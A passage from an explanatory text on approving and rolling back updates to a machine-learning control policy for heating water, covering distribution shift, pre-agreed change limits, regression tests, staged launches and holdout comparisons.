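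These calculations assume that the test conditions still match those of actual use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that online methods of this kind control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. This is a serious limitation, because changed conditions are often the reason for updating. The paper also warns that some methods limit error only relative to the best available series of updates, which could itself be poor.

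### Agreed limits and rollback

An operator and a regulator can also agree in advance on what may change. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers of medical software describe their planned changes and how they will keep the product safe after each one. For the tank, an agreement might allow retraining on recent temperatures with the same network and reward. A new thermometer, a different reward or a higher temperature limit would need new approval.

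Such an agreement makes reviews more manageable, but a permitted update can still be unsafe. Because of policy churn, changing only the data can produce a policy that behaves very differently, so the agreement should also specify regression tests and limits on the policy's behaviour.

Rollback reduces the harm from a wrong approval. Suppose a bad version overheats the water in each home on 1 day in 100. In a staged launch to 100 homes, it would cause about one incident a day, so restoring the old policy after three days would limit the total to about three. In 10,000 homes, it would cause about 100 incidents on the first day. To be able to roll back, the operator must keep the old parameters and check that they still work with the current equipment. If limescale has built up since the last update, the old policy may no longer be safe.

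Whether a policy should keep changing depends on whether bad updates or an outdated policy would do more harm. An operator could measure this by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of tanks on the original policy and comparing incidents over a year. For a fair comparison, the count for the updated tanks must include incidents caused by versions the operator later withdrew.
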